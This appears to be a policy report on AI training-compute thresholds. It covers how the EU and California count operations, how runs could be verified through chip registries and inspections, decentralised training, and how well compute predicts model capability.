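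The difference may be much larger for small models. To justify its lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models. For one with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 hours, it assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives 5.4 × 10^22, using 6ND and 9 trillion tokens. If these are the same model, the two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, and only the Commission's is above the threshold. Either the chips ran at about 4% of their peak speed or the hours include work that 6ND leaves out.

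The Commission also raised the threshold itself tenfold, from the 10^22 operations proposed in a working paper to 10^23, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It did so after deciding that some models in its original sample were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

### Short numbers, unused parameters and repeated steps

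Chips can handle numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers allow faster but less precise arithmetic. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak speed to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Precision does not appear in 6ND, so a training run takes the same number of operations in either format, but it can finish in about half the time with 8-bit numbers. A chip-based estimate will be off by a factor of two if it uses the peak speed for the wrong format.

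Regulators have to decide whether an operation on short numbers counts as much as one on long numbers. The European Commission counts them equally. Erben and colleagues support this, arguing that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers. The 2006 export measure excludes operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so it would count almost none of the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

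The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, whereas California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic would clearly come under the Californian definition but might argue that the European one does not apply.

Counting every operation equally is more complicated when a model uses numbers with very few bits. In a design called BitNet, the parameters take so few values that additions can replace multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the 6 in 6ND to as little as 0.16, which would lower the count for a run from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. However, they base this figure on the energy saved, not on the number of operations. The additions remain, so the number of operations would fall by much less.

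Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The other sub-networks do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. According to *UberWeb*, the Trinity Large model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's main threshold.

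Storing the intermediate results of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so training programs often discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2ND operations, or a third more arithmetic. The European Commission leaves these repeated operations out of its count. That is sensible for a proxy of capability, because the repetition saves memory without improving the model, but the legal count can therefore be well below the number of operations the chips performed.

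### Which work belongs to the model

The EU guidelines use two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they start from all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, because a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation (producing data with AI models) and fine-tuning alongside pretraining. SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

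| Type of compute | European Commission, 10^25 line | SB 53, 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | Counted, as private synthetic data | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
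| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a model from which another is distilled | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Recalculating steps to save memory | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The EU's rule on failed experiments excludes work whose only benefit is what the developer's staff learned from it. A company could use ten times as much compute on such experiments as on the final run without changing the total. Counting them would be hard, since one experiment can inform several later models and nobody could say how much of its compute to assign to each.

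The Commission treats private and public synthetic data differently. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. If the data are publicly accessible, it may leave those operations out, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding reusable synthetic data altogether, though they acknowledged that the recital supports counting it. Under the final rule, a developer can reduce its official total by publishing the data, without changing the model or its training.

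Reinforcement learning takes compute to generate the model's attempts at a task and to train on them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while training on it takes 6N. If the developer trains on only a small share of the attempts, or if the system searches through many possibilities to produce each one, most of the compute goes into generation. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the arithmetic.

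Whether to count post-training used to matter less for language models. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. A year later Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, reported that post-training had taken about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and they recommended including it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A developer can therefore benefit from a very large training run that does not appear in the distilled model's total.

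When a developer merges several models into one, the Commission's guidelines appear to require it to count the operations used to train all of them. A model built from ten others, each trained with 10^25 operations, would count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues had suggested a less strict rule for models combined into a mixture of experts, under which developers would count only the largest, because merging adds less capability than the total implies. They conceded that this could let a developer hide compute.

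### Modifying another company's model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the EU guidelines, such a company becomes legally responsible for the modified model, as its provider, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model takes more operations to train on the same data.

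If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, not knowing the original compute would cut the limit to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The Commission says few modifications currently exceed the limit. The rule seems to have a gap, since several companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them becoming the provider.

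An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have used a fixed number instead, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It includes the original run when counting a modified model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The natural reading is that a company does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another company's very large model, though the law does not say so directly.

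### One training run, two totals

Suppose a developer pretrains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which are synthetic. The synthetic tokens come from the developer's larger model, which has 400 billion active parameters and which the developer had earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens. The larger model generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best trillion and published none of them. In reinforcement learning, the new model then generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them.

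| Work | Operations | Erben and colleagues' advice | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.0 × 10^24 | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating attempts | 0.8 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Training on attempts | 0.6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Training the larger model | 36 × 10^24 | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Total** | | **8.6 × 10^24** | **1.3 × 10^25** |

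The model's total is below the EU's main threshold under the study's advice but above it under the Commission's rule. If the developer published all the synthetic data, the official total would fall back to 8.6 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. If every step had been ten times larger, the same two methods would have given totals on either side of California's threshold, and SB 53 does not specify which method is correct.

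### How much is physics and how much is convention

The number of operations in a training run cannot exceed what the chips could perform at peak speed in the time used. In 30.84 million GPU-hours, for example, H100s working on 16-bit numbers can perform at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The model's design and the number of training tokens also largely determine how much arithmetic is required. Two engineers with full information about a large pretraining run should therefore agree on the count to within a few tens of per cent, and often more closely.

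Which operations count toward a model's total is a matter of convention, and this can matter much more. In the example above, the total is 7.2 × 10^24 for pretraining alone and 4.9 × 10^25 if it includes the larger model's training, a nearly sevenfold difference even when everyone agrees on the measurements. Defenders of compute thresholds are right that the count is well defined once everyone uses the same detailed rules, but a statute that states only a number of operations does not supply those rules. The EU's counting rules are not binding on developers, and the Commission expects its list of exclusions to change as the technology does.

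Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold each year, so a twofold error amounts to six months of growth. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold used to filter for the largest models, provided the rules cover every major stage of training. It is less convincing for a cap, where a 50% difference could decide whether a government has broken a treaty. If two governments agreed on a cap of 10^24 operations but not on what to include, both could count honestly and still accuse each other of cheating.

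## Whether the count can be verified or falsified

Even when two governments agree on which operations to count, each still has to trust the other's total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

The claim that compute is hard to fake applies mostly to hardware. Performing 10^26 operations takes thousands of expensive chips, a building to hold them and a large supply of electricity. It is therefore hard to hide the ability to train a very large model, but much easier to misreport what the chips did.

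### What outsiders can see

Chip sales are the first thing governments could track. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the kind that efficient AI training needs, so officials could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them through sales and customs records. In December 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Such totals are less certain for particular countries because of smuggling, and chips don't give off radiation that border sensors could pick up, as nuclear material does.

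Outsiders can also find the buildings. By September 2026 Epoch AI's public directory, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. In November the group estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre, in Tennessee. This is impressive for a group with no right to inspect the sites, but the directory still left out more than half of the world's AI compute.

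Electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much arithmetic a site can do. It does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Small runs are also easy to miss. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The Colossus data centre in Memphis was built for 350 megawatts, more than 2,000 times as much.

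Cloud companies' records come closest to showing an individual training run. The companies already record which customer used which chips and for how long so they can bill for it, and this gives an upper limit on how many operations the customer could have run. Researchers have also trained programs to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They got that result in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records also leave out developers that own their chips, and one provider cannot see another's records.

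All four sources mainly reveal computing capacity. The largest sites in Epoch AI's December 2025 figures held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a site can perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is enough for nine training runs at California's threshold or 900 at the cap in the MIRI draft, but the owner could instead use the site to answer users' questions for the whole period. Estimates of a particular company's training runs are therefore weak, and Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders overestimate its training compute.

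Capacity is more useful for ruling things out. A company with only 1,000 H100s cannot have trained a model with 10^26 operations this year, because the chips would perform only about 3 × 10^25 even at their full rated speed.

### Checking a declared run

Inspectors under New START could count re-entry vehicles because the vehicles were still on the missile during inspections. Arithmetic operations end as soon as a chip performs them, and a chip that has just helped train a very large model looks the same as one that has been idle. The finished model remains, but its weights do not show how much data the developer used to train it, and the owner can copy or delete them. A verification scheme therefore has to create a lasting record during training.

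Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that would do this in six steps:

1. Governments record the serial number and owner of every advanced AI chip in a shared directory, and update it when someone resells or destroys a chip.
2. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the weights. The owner stores the copy, while the hash goes where the owner cannot alter it.
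3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order used, and full copies of the weights from intervals during training. At first it gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one account without revealing its secrets.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory and examine them in person. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
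5. For each hash, the developer identifies the transcript that explains it. The two sides load that transcript onto a cluster of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run, repeat the training from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and check that the results nearly match. (Small hardware differences prevent an exact match.)
6. If the transcript passes, inspectors use it to work out the run's total operations and to check any other rules, such as limits on the training data.

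Repeating only a few stretches matters because a full repetition would cost as much as the original run. Inspectors can also sample the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want to detect a forbidden run within 30 days. Shavit assumes that chips work at their full rated speed, which is the hardest case for inspectors because the run then needs the fewest chips. Performing 10^25 operations in 30 days would occupy about 3,860 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If the firmware takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, each of these chips has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A random chip therefore yields evidence with a probability q of about 0.037, and the number of chips that inspectors must check for a 90% chance of success is:

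n = log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − q) ≈ 62

Sixty-two chips a month is a modest burden. However, a snapshot proves a violation only if the firmware took it after the run had passed the limit. The calculation therefore applies only to operations beyond the limit, and the guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted size.

The scheme's biggest weakness is in the fifth step, because nobody has proved that a developer could not construct a false transcript that passes the test, and researchers have already beaten earlier versions of the test. Shavit treats this as an open problem, though it would help inspectors that developers must commit to a transcript before they know which checks inspectors will run. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other scientific computing, so governments would have to exempt some chips at first. Many chips already sold lack the necessary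 security features. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after it ends, they cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model.

A transcript covers one training run, but the EU total also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, possibly by another model on other chips. Inspectors would have to trace that compute too. Shavit suggests that firmware could take similar snapshots of models in use.

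### What exists and what still needs development

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table gives the main ones.

| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records, recognising AI training on cooperative systems, coarse power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection | Refusing cloud access, export controls, licences based on reported figures |
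| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, locating chips by signal delay | Limits on cluster size, wider controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training (including Shavit's scheme), secure hardware that confirms what a chip ran | Remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties' cryptographic approval before a run can start | Networking limits built into chips |

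The mechanisms for measuring the count itself all need more research. The H100 chip already contains counters that track operations, but engineers built them for debugging and an owner can access them through the firmware, so they would be poor evidence against someone determined to cheat. Secure hardware that attests to a chip's work has so far covered one chip at a time, while large training runs use thousands.

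Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A treaty that depended on these mechanisms could hardly begin before the early 2030s. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip.

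Physical inspection needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked on site, examined hardware and questioned staff could make it extremely hard to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed. This is plausible for known sites, since a large run lasts weeks or months and many employees would know about it, but inspection does not help with sites unknown to inspectors.

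Barnett and colleagues reach conclusions similar to Ansari's. They rate readiness as high for data-centre inspections and for tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, and low for monitoring built into chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari rated the methods alone, from published literature, and used their grades as a source.

### Training runs spread over many sites

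Most of these methods work best when a developer trains a model in one large data centre. In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that developers might not keep training this way. They were learning to train one model across several data centres. American officials had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, and Ball pointed out that anyone who wanted to avoid the check could use that threshold to decide how much compute to use at each facility. The government would then be less able to see the full size of the run.

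Splitting a training run across providers does not change the total compute counted under the law, but it makes the run harder to detect because no single provider sees all of it. Ball did not expect leading companies to hide their training this way. He also listed open questions, including how many sites a run could use and whether it could combine different companies' data centres or different kinds of chip.

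*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 governance paper, describes two ways to spread training across sites. In the first, a large technology company links several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites. Each site would still be enormous, so this version hardly affects detection. In the second, many separate owners of chips cooperate over the internet.

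Training over the internet is difficult because the chips in an ordinary run must exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged every update in full. Engineers avoid this by letting each participant train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes, but this makes training less efficient. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a single data centre for the same result, so a model trained this way would reach a legal threshold at a lower level of capability.

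The largest run of this kind so far appears to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with anyone who had suitable hardware free to join. The 6ND formula gives:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

That training compute is about half the MIRI cap, 1/21 of the EU's main threshold and less than 1/200 of California's, but nearly five times the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models. The model performs about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Training it also depended on scarce hardware. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre chips.

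Later projects trained smaller models. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. At that rate they would need more than four years to reach 10^24 operations. A 70-day competition on the same network as Covenant-72B ended in August 2026 and produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

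Epoch AI responds to the worry about decentralised training by arguing that the obstacle is the supply of chips rather than the technique. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

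This reply is convincing for thresholds near the frontier, such as California's, but less so for lower ones. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is twice the EU's main threshold and twenty times the MIRI cap.

### How many chips a run needs

A recent training run shows what each threshold means in hardware. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters that an open research project with ten full-time staff began training in August 2026. The project planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese article on the run, reports 11 NVIDIA racks, each with 72 GB200-generation chips, and a planned total of 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Over 90 days, that is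 about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per chip per day.

The table scales this up and down. Its last column converts the chips to H100s by rated speed and compares them with the world's stock in December 2025.

| Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Racks | Days with 10,000 chips | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 410 | 260 | 1 in 210 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 41 | 26 | 1 in 2,100 |
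| 10^24 | 290 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 in 21,000 |

These chip counts are probably high for a leading company. Marin's chips averaged less than a fifth of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, so a developer that reached 40% would need fewer than half as many. But at Marin's speed per chip, about 160 chips, as many as Covenant-72B's contributors had, would take five and a half months to reach 10^24, four and a half years to reach 10^25, and 45 years to reach 10^26.

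Four racks would fit in an ordinary server room, but 410 need a large, purpose-built data centre. Detecting smaller runs also takes proportionally more inspection. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year and that the world's chips equal 30 million H100s, about twice the December 2025 stock. By the same calculation, a threshold of 10^26 would need about 23 inspectors, and a threshold of 10^24 would need about 2,300.

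Governments that took the danger seriously could afford 2,300 inspectors. Chips missing from the directory are a harder problem, because inspectors cannot sample them. If 1% of the December 2025 stock were missing, the owners of those chips could complete two runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days at Marin's efficiency, or about 20 of 10^25, or more than 200 of 10^24. A directory could therefore be complete enough to enforce California's threshold but far too incomplete to enforce the MIRI cap.

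## How well compute predicts capability among models of the same period

Checking how many operations a developer used to train a model is worthwhile only if the number indicates what the model can do. Models released within a few months of each other are the fairest test, because their developers had access to roughly the same methods. The argument that more compute leads to more danger has three steps. More compute lowers a model's error at predicting text, lower error raises its test scores, and higher scores go with more dangerous capabilities. Researchers have a formula for the first step, a noisy trend for the second, and very little data on the third.

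### From compute to prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

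L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B, the terms come to 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 1.82. (The constants apply to DeepMind's own text and methods, so this is only an illustration.)

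Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. If it always strikes the best balance, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−c. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the exponent:

c = ab/(a + b) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154

Ten times more compute therefore cuts the loss above E by about 30% (a factor of 10^−0.154, or 0.70). Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, which imply a cut of about 34%.

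| Training compute | Loss above E | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.315 | 2.005 | 13.5% |
| 10^24 | 0.221 | 1.911 | 14.8% |
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 1.845 | 15.8% |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 1.799 | 16.5% |

Between the EU's main training-compute threshold and California's, total loss falls by only 2.5%, because most of the loss comes from text that no model could predict.

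Models trained with the same compute can still differ in loss. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would minimize loss for the compute used, because small models are cheaper to run. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a model trained with half the compute and the best balance of size and data.

### From prediction error to test scores

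Many tests give credit only for a correct final answer. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability q, its chance of solving the problem is q^20. At q = 80% it solves about 1% of such problems, at 90% about 12%, at 95% about 36% and at 99% about 82%. Smooth progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that other jumps may be real and occur when a model learns a new way of computing the answer. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though Heim and Koessler note that some of these reversals disappeared with further scaling.

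On average, scores rise with training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models trained with less than 10^24 operations barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Above that level, scores rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. The corresponding rise on difficult mathematics problems was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. These trends exclude several of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because no estimate of their compute was available.

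### From test scores to dangerous capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 38 benchmarks. One of them, Cybench, tests hacking, and none tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A high ECI is therefore a reason to suspect dangerous capabilities, but not a measurement of them.

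A single score also hides differences between fields. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If skill at intrusion depends more on software engineering than on mathematics, the overall ranking would put the wrong model first for intrusion. High scores also do not guarantee competence at ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

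The harm a model can do also depends on factors besides its capability that don't change when a developer doubles its training compute. Heim and Koessler point to how many people want to misuse the model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks.

### How widely models of the same period differ

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how training compute relates to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for release date and developer, ten times more compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45%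 across those from major developers.

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from breaking down the scores of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the beginning and end of the period, which came out 19 months apart. The result is good evidence that growing compute budgets drove progress, but it does not show that compute predicts how models released in the same month rank. It also relies on an estimate that training GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With the lower figure, the study's formula still attributes about 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds points of improvement to compute.

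Mertens and colleagues divided the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half by compute, and found that a tenfold increase in compute brought less than half as much benefit in the larger half (0.47 against 1.10). Compute is therefore a weaker guide to capability in the range where legal thresholds lie. They also found that, even within one developer and after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. By comparison, the EU's main threshold and California's differ by a factor of ten. Some of the 41-fold spread must reflect specialisation and errors in the data, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

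Much of the variation in capability among models with similar pretraining compute arises after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how well a model could do with good post-training, given its pretraining compute. For each amount of compute, they estimated a threshold score that only 2% of post-trained models would beat, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the threshold stayed within two percentage points of the prediction. On mathematics, the threshold kept rising over time. Among models with no post-training, larger ones frequently scored below smaller ones.

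Compute predicts the upper limit of what a skilled person could get out of a model more reliably than it predicts how any one model will perform. A regulator worried about misuse wants to know that limit, so this is a better argument for compute than a correlation with average scores. However, the check covered mainly models with public weights, and only periods up to March 2025.

### When the model with less compute is stronger

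Epoch AI's table comparing American and Chinese models lists ECI scores and estimated training compute. For scale, the best models gained about ten ECI points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model | Released (2025) | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.2 |
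| Llama 4 Scout | April | 4.1 × 10^24 | 129.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | April | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.4 |
| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored four points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about an eighth of the compute, although Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came within about two points of Grok 4 with a hundredth of the compute. Models trained with similar compute can also score very differently. Llama 4 Scout and the first Qwen3-235B were released in the same month but scored almost ten points apart, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

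Capability was much more strongly correlated with compute in 2023 than in 2025. For 16 models from 2023 in the table, ranging from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of compute is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It is 0.35 for ten models from the first half of 2025 and 0.68 for seven from the second half. These samples are too small for the exact values to mean much, but the fall since 2023 is hard to attribute to chance. A narrower range of compute does not explain it either, since the ten models from early 2025 differ in compute by a factor of about 170.

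Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to methods developers found in late 2024 for training models to reason through problems. A modest amount of this training could replace roughly nine-tenths of the pretraining. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller base model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too long. Epoch AI gives the example of o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. Reasoning training likely added less than 10% to the compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 was allowed to think for longer when answering. A compute threshold counts all training operations equally, although by 2025 some were clearly more useful than others.

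The mismatch may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected developers to apply the new methods to larger models and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Such predictions are hard to test because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The table gives no compute for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models at the end of 2025.

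### The case for compute and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler knew that compute was an imperfect proxy when they defended it in 2024. They argued that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and that this chain, though weak, is good enough for choosing which models to examine. Because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, it can protect the weights from theft during training.

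Their other main argument is that a high threshold affects only a few well-funded companies, since they estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the same year, made this its central point. It argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless models, and that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

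In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because cleaner data and better post-training can substitute for compute. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She also showed that a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard scored below the best small ones.

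Her examples compare parameter counts, which exaggerates the point. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Llama's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train.

Later data support Hooker on uncertainty and the speed of change. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, yet GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 within six months with about a sixth of the compute. Their argument that a developer cannot cut compute without losing capability holds for a fixed training method, but developers can now choose between methods that differ roughly tenfold in how much pretraining they need. Transformer's claim that the leading models are those with the most compute was no longer reliable by early 2025.

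Heim and Koessler's practical arguments have held up better. Developers still know before training how much compute they plan to use, and large runs are still expensive. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or about $100 million per 10^26 operations. The second advantage will shrink slowly as computing gets cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^26 operations will cost a tenth as much after seven years.

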